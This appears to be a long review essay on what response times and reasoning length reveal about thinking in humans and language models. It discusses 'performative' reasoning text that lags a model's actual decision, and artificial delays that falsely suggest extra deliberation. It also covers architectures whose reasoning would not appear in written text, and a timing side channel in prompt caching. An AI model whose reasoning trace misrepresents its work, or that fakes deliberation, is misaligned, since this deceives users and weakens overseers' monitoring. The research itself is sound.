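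The difficulty of the question helps explain which answers change. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on questions that mostly required recall and on harder science questions. They made each model answer at different points in its reasoning, and had another model read the text up to each point and identify the final answer, if the text indicated one. On the recall questions, the tested model's answer usually matched its final one from the start, but the other model couldn't identify that answer from the text until later. On the science questions, both methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

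This contrast was much sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. The researchers measured the difference between how quickly the two methods improved, which should be near zero if the text reveals the answer as the model reaches it. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS it was 0.334 and 0.185, so even on hard questions its written reasoning did not reveal the answer as soon as the model reached it.

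Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as though undecided after becoming confident of its answer. But some of this text could be checking, as when a student confirms a quick answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and checking can be useful even if the answer stays the same. Signs of doubt in the text do seem to be related to changes in the model's confidence. When a model backtracked or wrote that it had suddenly realised something, its internal activity nearly always showed a large change of confidence somewhere in the same response, though not consistently at the same moment.

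## How people judge minds by their speed

When a thinker's own account is missing or unreliable, an observer may have little to go on except the pause before the answer. Psychologists have tested what people conclude from such pauses, usually by staging them and asking volunteers what the other person was thinking. Researchers can use staged pauses to test whether people's judgements are consistent, but often can't test whether they are accurate, because no real thinking took place during the pause.

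### Three seconds or twenty

Children as young as 30 months expect a speaker who says "um" to refer to an unfamiliar object. Richardson and Keil, who cite this finding, tested when children start to draw explicit conclusions from how long an answer takes.

Experimenters taught a puzzle to adults and to children aged 5 to 10. The video-game character Mario has to collect every treasure on a map by the shortest route, but may not pick up two in a row of the same colour or shape. Participants then watched cartoon figures look at maps. After either about 3 or about 20 seconds, each figure started an engine to signal that he thought he knew the route. The experimenters never mentioned time or difficulty.

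In the first experiment, 90 children and 45 adults judged whether each figure was remembering the road from the day before or working it out for the first time. In the second, the same number of new participants learned that every figure was new to the game and judged whether each one had found the right road or made a mistake. Both experiments used a scale from 1 to 4, so 2.5 is neutral.

| Age | Remembering (1) or working out (4), after 3 s | The same, after 20 s | Wrong (1) or right (4), after 3 s | The same, after 20 s |
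|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 2.13 | 2.75 | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| 8–10 | 1.80 | 3.21 | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Adults | 1.47 | 3.45 | 1.77 | 2.76 |

All three groups attributed fast answers to memory and slow ones to fresh reasoning, and the contrast grew with age. Taken separately, the five- and six-year-olds did not differ clearly from chance. Three-year-olds can tell that 3 seconds is closer to 4 than to 1, so the youngest children probably had more trouble interpreting the times than perceiving them.

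They did better on a question about cheating. Two figures were both new to the game, but one wore goggles that showed him the answer. When an engine started after 3 seconds, 71% of the youngest group said it belonged to the cheater, as did 84% of the older children and 91% of the adults.

In the second experiment, every group expected the fast answers to be wrong, but only the older children and adults clearly had more faith in the slow ones. Participants also compared two figures who had solved the same puzzle correctly, one in 3 seconds and the other in 20. The older children thought the fast one was better at the game, while the younger children and the adults showed no preference. Richardson and Keil suggest that the adults attributed the fast solution to luck.

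The third experiment tested 96 children aged 6 to 8 and 32 adults. A person drew a card that participants could not see, which showed either a hard map or an easy one with the treasures in a convenient row. The person rang a bell after 3 or 20 seconds, and participants guessed which map it was, from 1 (definitely easy) to 4 (definitely hard). The average rating was 1.97 after 3 seconds and 2.41 after 20 seconds at age six, 1.94 and 2.58 at seven, 1.55 and 2.48 at eight, and 1.12 and 3.88 among adults.

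The children therefore treated a quick answer as a sign of an easy puzzle, but hardly treated a slow one as a sign of a hard puzzle. This is partly reasonable, since people can also be slow at an easy puzzle because they are distracted or careful. When participants knew whether both cards held easy maps or both held hard ones, every age group thought a 3-second answer was more likely to be right if the maps were easy.

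The cartoon figures had no memories and solved no puzzles, so participants could not be right or wrong about whether the figures were remembering. The second experiment comes closest to testing accuracy, because Richardson and Keil say that even 20 seconds is too short to solve the hard puzzles except by luck. Participants were right to distrust the 3-second answers. But adults were wrong to be mildly confident in the 20-second answers, and the youngest children, who were neutral, were more accurate.

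### Inferring preference from hesitation

Suppose a friend instantly chooses a film over a hike but takes a long time to choose a film over a museum. She probably likes museums more than hiking, although she has never compared the two. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, modeled this inference by running the diffusion model backwards, so that an observer estimates the drift rate from a choice and the time it took.

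The model assumes that the drift rate is β(u₁ − u₂), where u₁ and u₂ measure how much the chooser likes each option and β is their sensitivity to the difference. The boundaries lie at a distance θ on either side of a neutral starting point, so a higher θ means more caution. Before the choice, the observer assumes that the chooser's liking for any item follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chooser then takes the first option after t seconds, and the noise is 1, Bayes' theorem gives this estimate of how much more they like it:

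estimated difference = βθ / (½ + β²t)

The longer a choice takes, the weaker the preference it suggests. With the values that Gates and colleagues fitted, β = 0.42 and θ = 2.08, the estimated strength is 0.85 after 3 seconds and about half that, 0.42, after 9.

People came close to this. In the first experiment, 415 participants watched videos of someone taking 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between the contents of two bowls. They rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong). The average rating fell by 2.87 points for each extra second, from about 36 after 3 seconds to 19 after 9. About one participant in ten ignored the time and always gave the highest rating.

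The second experiment gave 478 people problems like the one about the film and the museum. In one version, someone chose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, and participants predicted whether that person would choose B or C. They leaned towards C, as the model predicts, but by only 8 points out of a possible 50. If the person had instead chosen B over A quickly and C over A slowly, participants leaned towards B by 14.5 points. Under the model, these two cases are equally informative, so people evidently found it harder to rank two rejected items than two chosen ones. When the choices alone settled the order, participants leaned the right way by 22 to 25 points.

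An observer using the formula should also allow for the chooser's caution. Doubling θ doubles the estimate at every response time, and so doubles the gap between a fast choice and a slow one. A quick choice by a careful person is therefore strong evidence of preference, while a careless person might have chosen quickly anyway. In three more experiments, Gates and colleagues described the chooser as careful or careless. Participants inferred stronger preferences from careful choosers in all three. But speed affected their inferences significantly more for careful choosers in only one experiment, which used text messages, and the evidence there was weak. Many participants had not accepted the descriptions. In the text-message experiment, only a quarter correctly identified the careless chooser at least three times out of four.

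The results show that people treat hesitation roughly as both the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator imply they should. The two models fitted the first two experiments equally well, so we can't conclude that people have a diffusion model in their heads.

This again shows consistency rather than accuracy, because the person in the videos was following a script. Gates and colleagues also describe a game designed by Frydman and Krajbich that comes closer to testing accuracy. Each player receives a private clue about a hidden fact and sees what earlier players chose. Players take longer when their own clue conflicts with the earlier choices, so a slow choice is evidence of that conflict. When the earlier choices were wrong, participants who could also see how long those choices had taken were more likely to trust their own clue, and they did better in the game.

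### Whether a speaker knows the answer

In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) asked people general-knowledge questions, recorded how strongly they felt they knew each answer, and tested whether they could recognise it. Other people then listened to the spoken replies and judged whether the speaker knew the answer. They were less inclined to think so if an answer came after a long pause or with a rising tone. But when the speaker gave no answer, a long pause made listeners more inclined to think the speaker knew it. Somebody who takes five seconds to say "I don't know" may have come close to remembering, while an immediate "I don't know" probably means the speaker has nothing to search for.

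Brennan and Williams then edited recordings so that the pause before a reply lasted either 1 or 5 seconds. The longer pause again made listeners doubt speakers who gave an answer and credit those who gave none with more knowledge. Filling the pause with "um" or "uh" instead of leaving it silent had the same two effects. Brennan and Williams found no sign that "um" and "uh" differ in meaning, which counts against Clark and Fox Tree's later view that speakers use the two words to signal delays of different lengths.

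The unedited replies gave listeners real information, and Brennan and Williams conclude that listeners can interpret what speakers reveal about their own state of knowledge. Such judgements can be accurate about how sure a speaker feels, which is different from whether the speaker is right. With the edited replies, the judgements could be consistent but not accurate, because the editor had chosen the pause.

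How much a speaker hesitates also depends on the setting. According to *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, people say "uh" and "um" less often when they can see their listener. Someone who sounds unsure on the phone might therefore sound more confident giving the same answer in person.

### Quick people and charisma

Quick responders also tend to seem more charismatic to their friends. Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic* describes two studies by William von Hippel and colleagues, with 417 participants in total. The researchers timed how quickly people followed 30 easy instructions, such as "Name a precious gem", and asked their friends to rate their charisma. In Harvard Business Review's *Fast thinkers are more charismatic*, von Hippel says the fast thinkers could name a gem in 0.4 seconds, while the slow ones took more than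 0.9. Faster people got higher ratings even after the researchers controlled for intelligence and personality, and intelligence did not predict the ratings once they controlled for speed.

The friends were rating people they already knew, not reacting to the timed answers, so the studies don't show that a fast answer makes someone seem charismatic. The measure is also partly circular, because the charisma score in the first study combined ratings of how charismatic, funny and quick-witted a person was, and rating someone's quick-wittedness is close to rating how fast they think. The friends may therefore have been partly judging speed, and judging it accurately.

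It is harder to say what would make a judgment of charisma accurate, because charisma is largely a matter of how a person strikes others. But the studies do count against treating quickness as a sign of broader social skill, since speed did not predict how well people handled conflict or interpreted other people's feelings.

### Slow colleagues and slow algorithms

People sometimes judge others more favourably for deciding slowly. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes an earlier experiment about two people who each find a wallet full of cash and keep it. Observers thought the one who took longer to decide was less dishonest, because hesitation suggested an inner conflict. On a difficult task, a delay can suggest effort instead.

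Efendić and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,928 people to test whether the same holds for machines. In most of them, participants imagined working as, for example, a sales officer who had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. They read that each prediction had arrived quickly or slowly (for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause") and rated its accuracy.

In the third study, which had 486 participants, the colleague's predictions averaged 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 7 when they were slow and 3.34 when they were quick. The algorithm's averaged 4.69 when slow and 4.91 when quick. Slowness therefore raised the colleague's average by 1.51 points and lowered the algorithm's by 0.22.

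Participants thought that slower predictions had taken more effort, whether a human or an algorithm made them. But 81% said that predicting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. The more effort they thought the colleague had made, the more accurate they judged the prediction. Perceived effort made no difference for the algorithm, so it can't explain why slowness made people judge the algorithm less favorably. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may think a slow algorithm is faulty.

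Efendić and colleagues next varied the difficulty, in two versions with 100 people each. Participants read that the prediction relied on nine or ten useful pieces of information, which made it easy, or on only one or two, which made it very difficult. Slow predictions now seemed more accurate than fast ones when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they seemed less accurate in one version and no different in the other. The researchers consider difficulty the main factor, but it can't be the only one, because participants in both versions still judged slowness more favorably in human predictions than in the algorithm's.

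The remaining studies tested only algorithms. In one, 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches. Each person read about only fast predictions or only slow ones. Slow predictions were rated 0.44 points lower than fast ones for the first match and 0.78 lower for the last, so people became less forgiving of slowness with experience. In another study, participants were more willing to ignore an algorithm and ask a colleague when its prediction was slow. When the prediction was fast, they were about as willing to do this as people who knew nothing about the algorithm's speed, which suggests that slowness reduces trust but speed doesn't increase it.

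In the final study, two hundred people saw football predictions with response times of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds, and picked three to bet on. They earned five pence for each correct one. They chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time, even though the response times were assigned at random and the fast predictions were no more likely to be right.

### A chatbot that waits

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 American adults, all regular users of AI assistants, to complete three tasks with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half did creative work, such as writing a slogan, and half worked on advice, such as what a colleague should consider before accepting a job offer. Every reply began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and then appeared at the same rate for everyone.

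| Delay before each reply | Thoughtfulness, out of 7 | Participants who noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5.76 | 27% |
| 9 s | 6.09 | 66% |
| 20 s | 6.11 | 82% |

Participants wrote their own requests, so they did not all read the same replies. But they all used the same model and were randomly assigned a delay, so the groups should have received replies of about the same quality. Both longer delays raised ratings of thoughtfulness. Participants also found the replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). The delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, or on whether the replies met expectations. It also did not affect how many requests people made.

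The effect on thoughtfulness is small. The gap of about a third of a point is roughly a third of a standard deviation, and delay explains about 4% of the variation in ratings after accounting for the kind of task. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random person from the 9-second group would give a higher rating than a random person from the 2-second group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if delay made no difference. Testing seven ratings also makes a false positive more likely. After a simple correction for this, the effect on thoughtfulness is just statistically significant by the usual standard, and the effect on usefulness is not.

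Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, including someone in the 20-second group who wrote that the wait "made me question if my internet cut off".

### Why the two findings differ

Slowness made StatCast's predictions seem less accurate and GPT-4o's replies seem more thoughtful. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. Efendić and colleagues asked people how accurate a prediction was and how willing they were to use it. Trust, the closest rating in the chatbot experiment, did not change. People may find a slow reply more thoughtful without thinking it more likely to be true.

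The tasks also differed. A sales forecast is a calculation, and most people thought it was easy for an algorithm, so a long wait suggested that something was wrong. A slogan or career advice has no single right answer, and users may expect it to take some thought. Expected difficulty is the best-supported explanation, because judgements of speed changed when Efendić and colleagues changed the difficulty. But Tan and colleagues did not ask how hard people thought the tasks were for the chatbot.

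StatCast was also a statistical tool, whereas a chatbot replies in sentences and takes turns, so people may interpret its pauses as they would a person's. The StatCast studies appeared in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. By 2026, AI companies let users choose between quick replies and slower ones with more reasoning, so regular users had some reason to associate waiting with better answers.

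Finally, Efendić and colleagues' participants only read about the delays, and most of them saw both fast and slow predictions. Each person in the chatbot experiment waited in real time and experienced only one delay. Because the experiments differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

### Changing the pause without changing the reasoning

The server in the chatbot experiment requested GPT-4o's reply immediately, then held it in memory until the 2, 9 or 20 seconds were up. The longer wait made the replies seem more thoughtful, although the model had done nothing extra. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow their tools' replies.

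They also warn that this could be deceptive, citing a classification of misleading designs that includes "performative deliberation", in which hesitation or slow pacing simulates mental effort and leads users to think a system reasoned more than it did. The risk may be greatest for people who know too little about the subject to judge the reply on its merits. A designer might justify a pause as giving users time to think and making them less likely to accept bad advice, but this doesn't justify disguising the pause as computation. A message inviting the user to reread the question would provide the same time without the false impression.

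Speakers can delay an answer on purpose too. Someone who decides at once to keep a wallet can wait ten seconds before saying so, and someone who doesn't know an answer can pause before admitting it. Gates and colleagues cite evidence that people who expect others to judge their decisions adjust how they decide to seem trustworthy. A fast answer is harder to fake because it takes preparation or a willingness to guess.

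Tan and colleagues recommend telling users about deliberate delays or letting them control the pace. Otherwise users can't easily tell whether a delay is deliberate. In the experiment, the pulsing cursor shown during the wait looked the same whether the model was still computing or the server was holding back a finished reply.

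## What the speed of an AI model's answer shows

Even without a deliberate delay like the one the server added in the chatbot experiment, the wait for a language model's answer depends on how busy the company's computers are and how much the customer pays, as well as on the model's reasoning.

### What fills the wait

A request first travels to the company's servers, where it may queue behind others. The model then reads the prompt, which includes the user's message, any earlier conversation and any attached documents. It can process all the prompt's tokens at once, but it has to write its own text one token at a time. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, the user waits for that too, although companies often hide this text or show only a summary.

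The delay before the visible answer is therefore roughly

response time = travel and queueing + reading the prompt + reasoning tokens / writing speed

and the answer itself then takes time to appear. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, text appeared at 25 tokens a second after the initial delay, so a 500-token reply needed another 20 seconds.

The same reasoning can take a model more or less time, depending on how fast it generates tokens. Suppose it writes the same 1,900 tokens of hidden reasoning and 100-token answer at two speeds. At 50 tokens a second, the answer starts after 38 seconds and finishes after 40, leaving out time spent queueing and reading the prompt. At 1,000 tokens a second, it starts after 1.9 seconds and finishes after 2.

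Companies sell one model at two speeds. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a page of technical documentation, describes a setting that makes the same model write up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second without changing its capabilities. At that rate, the 40-second reply would take 16 seconds. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the price of the company's most capable generally available model as $40 per million output tokens at normal speed and $80 in fast mode, so the 2,000 tokens would cost 8 cents at normal speed and 16 cents in fast mode. An observer who saw only the two waits might wrongly think that the customer who paid for fast mode had asked an easier question.

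The hidden reasoning can be much longer than the answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of using reasoning models across many test runs. If we ignore the cost of reading the prompt, a 100-token answer at that share would come with almost 1,800 tokens of reasoning.

### Seconds, tokens and computation

People who say that a model "thought for longer" may mean that it took more time, wrote more tokens or did more computation. These don't always increase together.

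A standard language model does nearly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. As a rule of thumb, it performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Later tokens take somewhat more computation because the model has more earlier text to refer back to. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count toward the total.

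The table applies the rule to four invented cases in which the total computation is the same.

| Case | Seconds | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 50 tokens a second | 40 | 2,000 | 32 trillion |
| The same model, 1,000 tokens a second | 2 | 2,000 | 32 trillion |
| The same model, four attempts of 500 tokens side by side, 50 tokens a second each | 10 | 2,000 | 32 trillion |
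| 80 billion parameters, 50 tokens a second | 4 | 200 | 32 trillion |

For a single model, token count is a much better guide to effort than response time, because it doesn't depend on hardware speed or queue length. The last row shows why it is a poor way to compare models of different sizes. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) describes even token count as a coarse measure of how much computation a model does, and suggests that the number of layers that contribute to each token may be a better one.

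Response time indicates reasonably well how much text a model generated, if everything else stays the same. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on setting up engineering simulations and found that response time was almost proportional to the number of tokens. Switching reasoning on raised the count from a few dozen tokens to a few thousand and made some models more than ten times slower. It also helped them choose the right components for the simulation.

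### The problems that take people longer

If token counts measure effort, a model might write more on the problems that people find harder. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, a 2025 study, compared the length of a model's written reasoning with people's response times on the same problems. In four areas of reasoning, the model wrote more on the problems that took people longer within one type of task, and more on the types of task that were slower for people overall. MIT News reports that the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko led the research.

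Part of the match between a model's reasoning length and people's response times could come from the length of the questions, because a long question takes people longer to read and may also give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examined this using a task in which people and models chose the best of several explanations. Question length correlated with people's response times at 0.67, accounting for about 45% of the variance. After the researchers controlled for question length, reasoning length still correlated with human response time. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, this correlation was very unlikely to be due to chance, and it was about the same when they counted only the questions that both people and the model had answered correctly.

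Other tasks gave weaker results. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built from made-up words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more about the items that took people longer, but the results across models did not support a general match between how much a model wrote and how long people took. People react to the parts of an unfamiliar word, such as a familiar-looking ending, but the models showed little sensitivity to them. The items may therefore have been hard for people for reasons that hardly affected the models, which would explain why the two did not generally match.

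Researchers have found that models reason longer on some problems that also take people longer. This may be because harder problems take more work, whatever the method. Two people who sort a pack of cards by different methods will both take longer with a bigger pack. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) tested this explanation on decisions about whether to remove social media posts, and found that difficulty increased both human response times and the length of models' reasoning. The researchers warn that such correlations don't show that people and models use the same procedure.

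An earlier result concerns models that answer without written reasoning. On logic problems, these models were more confident on the items that people answered faster. Confidence was measured as the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. So a model's confidence can reflect what people find difficult even when the model writes out no reasoning.

The 2025 study drew several published criticisms, including that the written reasoning might be a performance rather than a record of the work. One reply, cited in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, argues that the text need not be faithful to account for how much effort human thinking takes. This seems right, since a pupil's rough work may leave out the decisive idea and still run to more pages on harder questions. But then a match between the text's length and human effort is no evidence that the text is faithful.

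*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports that the reasoning lengths of two GPT-OSS models tracked human effort about equally well regardless of how much reasoning the user asked for. An observer can therefore learn something by comparing one model's reasoning lengths on different problems at the same setting, but a single length mostly reflects the setting and the model.

### Longer reasoning and better answers

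Ballon and colleagues, who cut models' reasoning short at different points, also found that shorter reasoning went with higher accuracy. They could not control for question difficulty, and they think the models wrote more when a question gave them trouble. People likewise answer easy general-knowledge questions faster and more accurately than hard ones.

Finding out whether extra reasoning helps requires keeping the question the same. Ballon and colleagues did this in another experiment, which tested whether a stronger model could recover from a weaker one's mistakes. They gave the stronger model the weaker model's partial reasoning on science questions where that reasoning led to a wrong answer.

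| Share of the weaker model's reasoning supplied | Right when answering at once | Right after more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 21–34% | 43–68% |
| First 80% | 16–25% | 26–50% |

Longer reasoning went with lower accuracy across different questions, but more reasoning on the same questions helped considerably. It helped less when the model started from a longer stretch of bad reasoning.

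Some of the extra text does little to improve the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a small model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which tend to begin another round of checking. Its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter at every level of difficulty, with very little loss of accuracy. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one might benefit more from the extra checking. But *The Reasoning Tax* also found diminishing returns in a much stronger model. When GPT-5.5 moved from its "high" to its "xhigh" setting on graduate-level science questions, reasoning rose from 76.7% of the cost to 85.5%. If the other costs stayed the same, the model did nearly 80% more reasoning. *The Reasoning Tax* concludes that such increases often bring only small gains in accuracy.

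Several short attempts can work better than one long one. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one long attempt at a mathematical proof with several attempts that skipped the usual reasoning. A program could check every proof, so one success was enough. On one set of problems, the short attempts solved 36.4% and the long ones 34.8%. The short attempts used about a quarter as many tokens in total, and finished in less than a sixth of the time because they ran in parallel. This approach depends on a reliable checker, and it would be harder to pick out the good attempt on a question such as which job to accept.

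### Answers with no written reasoning

Researchers can also switch off the written reasoning and see what a model still gets right. Without it, Ballon and colleagues' models answered 40–50% of a large set of exam questions correctly. The questions had up to ten options, so guessing would have got about a tenth right. But a model may remember the answer to an exam question, so the score doesn't show how much it can work out.

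Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested this more directly by counting the facts, or hops, that a model has to combine. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" takes two hops, from the film to its director and from the director to a year. They tested 15 open models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters. In one version, the models had to recall the facts from memory. They used a chain of facts only after checking that the model could answer a question about each fact separately. In another version, they put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains that led elsewhere.

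The table gives the results for three leading open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

| Hops | Facts in the prompt | Facts in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | At least 94% | – |
| 4 | 81% (Kimi) | 12% or less |
| 6 | 29% (Kimi) | 2–6% |

The models therefore often failed to combine two facts that they could recall one at a time. When the prompt gave the real names as well as the facts, so that the models could draw on both sources, they still answered 36–71% of six-hop questions correctly.

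An unfamiliar network was harder still. Detkov and colleagues listed the links between 50 to 60 points with random two-letter names, then asked the three models to name a point exactly one, two or three links away from a given one. The models could name a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9–40% of the time and one three links away 12–24%. The networks averaged three links per point, so a point picked at random would be two links away about 14% of the time and three links away about 25%. The models therefore did no better than random guessing at three links.

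The number of hops in a question doesn't convert neatly into the time a person would need to answer it. Someone who knows who directed *Jaws* and when he was born can say almost at once when the film's director was born, but would probably need a minute or more with a pencil to find a point three links away in a list of about 80 links. The *Jaws* question was also easier for the models, but the gap between facts in the prompt and facts in memory has no obvious counterpart in human time.

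Smaller models can hardly combine remembered facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on perhaps the simplest two-hop question. A model learns that one person was born in the same year as another. To give the first person's year of birth, it has to recall who the second person is and when they were born. Every model scored at least 99.1% when one hop was enough. With two hops, the best reached about 50% and most were close to guessing. The researchers expect larger models with more training to do better. Detkov and colleagues' results on questions answered from memory are at least consistent with this, though the questions were different. They tested only open models, so closed ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 may also do better.

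### Many steps inside one token

A model that fails at two hops can still do a lot of computation before its first word. A standard language model is a stack of layers. The first layer processes the text so far, each later layer processes the results of the one before it, and the last determines the next token. The model can do an enormous amount of computation in parallel within each layer, but only a limited number of steps in sequence before each token. The last layer's results can return to the first only as a written token, so long calculations in which each step needs the previous result have to go through the text.

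*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates how many steps in a row a model could take between one token and the next. It breaks the model's computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and counts the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time before their totals are added together. Adding n numbers takes log₂n steps, rounded up.

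For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the longest chain is at most

4,370 + 8 log₂T for the model with 1 billion parameters

11,322 + 20 log₂T for the model with 27 billion

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text each model can handle, the limits are 4,490 and 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps for the small model and 20 for the large one. An immediate one-word answer can thus rest on thousands of successive operations, and on billions in total. The quality of those operations depends on earlier training, as with the chess network that played at grandmaster level without searching.

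These operations are far smaller than steps in an argument. Finding one fact among millions may take many of them, so a model can carry out thousands and still fail to combine two facts. The figures are also upper limits, since there may be a shorter way to compute the same result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to exclude one shortcut, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input, because it would make any computation look shallow, much as Block's machine would make any conversation look easy.

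*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) used a related measure to compare open models, and found that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Some proposed designs would change this, for example by feeding a model's internal results straight back to its first layer without turning them into words. The model could then do long chains of reasoning that never appeared in its text, and counting the written tokens would no longer show how much reasoning the model had done.

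### Detecting stored prompts

In one case, outsiders did use timing to discover that an AI service had done some of its work earlier. Many providers store the results of reading a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words, which saves a lot of computation. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 to read new text and $0.20 per million for stored text.

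Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tried to detect this from response times. In September and October 2024 they tested 17 providers, measuring 250 response times for new prompts and 250 for prompts they had sent before at each one. Every prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters, so there was practically no chance that another customer had already sent the same one. They limited replies to a single token to minimize the time spent writing, and mixed the two kinds of prompt in random order so that a busy server or slow connection would affect both alike. They counted a difference as real only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

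Gu and colleagues found that repeated prompts got faster replies at eight of the 17 providers they tested. They then repeated the test with prompts that shared only their first 95% and came from different accounts. At seven providers, one customer's prompt sped up the reply to an unrelated customer. In principle, someone could have used this to check whether a stranger had recently sent a particular text. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them.

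The timing was informative because Gu and colleagues knew which prompts were new and the two sets were otherwise alike. The questioner in the von Neumann story could not make this comparison, because he had no similar puzzle that von Neumann had certainly never heard. Even in Gu's experiment, the time taken for a single reply often didn't show whether the prompt was a repeat. For most providers, response times scored around 0.8 for identifying repeated prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With much shorter prompts the score fell towards 0.5, so the method would not work on a question as short as the fly puzzle.

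The providers had stored only the processed prompt, so the model still had to generate a new reply. A fast reply of this kind therefore doesn't show whether the model had solved the problem before.

A provider may be storing prompts even when response times show no difference. DeepSeek openly stores prompts, and its replies included a count of the stored tokens they had used, confirming that repeated prompts drew on them. But the response times for new and repeated prompts were indistinguishable. Gu and colleagues point out that a provider could also create this result on purpose by delaying replies to stored prompts until they took as long as the others. Customers would lose the faster replies, but the provider would still save the computation.

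## Tests that tell the explanations apart

An observer can test people much as Gu and colleagues tested AI providers, by changing one thing at a time: the question, the time allowed or the means of answering.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | Alter the problem so that the old answer is wrong | The person slows down sharply or gives the old answer |
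| Remembered method | Change the numbers, then alter the problem so that the method fails | New numbers cause little trouble, but the other change does |
| Trained skill | Give new problems from inside and outside the person's field | Answers stay fast and accurate only inside the field |
| Quick reasoning | Give new problems that need more steps | Answers stay accurate, and each step adds some time |
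| Guess | Ask more questions | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Slow reasoning | Set a deadline | The person makes more errors than others who answer equally fast |
| Caution | Set a deadline | Speed and errors rise together, to about the levels of other people |
| Verbalisation delay | Let people point or press a key | The gap between this person and others shrinks |

An altered problem may be harder than the original, so the observer also needs to know how the change affects people who have never seen the original.

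### Changing the problem

Von Neumann's questioner could have asked a second puzzle, in which the cyclists start 60 miles apart, one rides at 10 miles per hour and the other at 20, and the fly does 25. The shortcut is hardly any harder, since the cyclists meet after two hours and the fly covers 50 miles. But the series is much harder to sum, because the gap between the cyclists shrinks to a third on one leg and to a seventh on the next. Someone who sums the series should therefore take noticeably longer over this version, unless the extra work makes them look for a shortcut.

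In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI models and 100 people on riddles and altered versions of them. One of the 30 riddles asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the originals.

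To check whether the models remembered the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each and asked for the rest. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of recall, because a riddle that was merely easy to understand should have been easier in both versions.

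The human scores are weaker evidence that people reason flexibly, because someone who took every question literally would miss the tricks in the originals and get all the altered versions right. The models also answered without extended reasoning, and one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its approach on most of the altered riddles.

Changes that leave the answer the same reveal less, because a model may still recall the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval that typically works only if the wording has changed little. In *Reveree* (2026), renaming and paraphrasing one collection of computer-security puzzles changed models' success rates by at most five percentage points, although the models could recall some of the answers from the descriptions alone. The models may have been able to solve the puzzles without recalling the answers, or they may have recognised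 the puzzles in the new wording.

*MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models questions that required reasoning about the text. All nine did significantly worse when the replacement changed the answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same.

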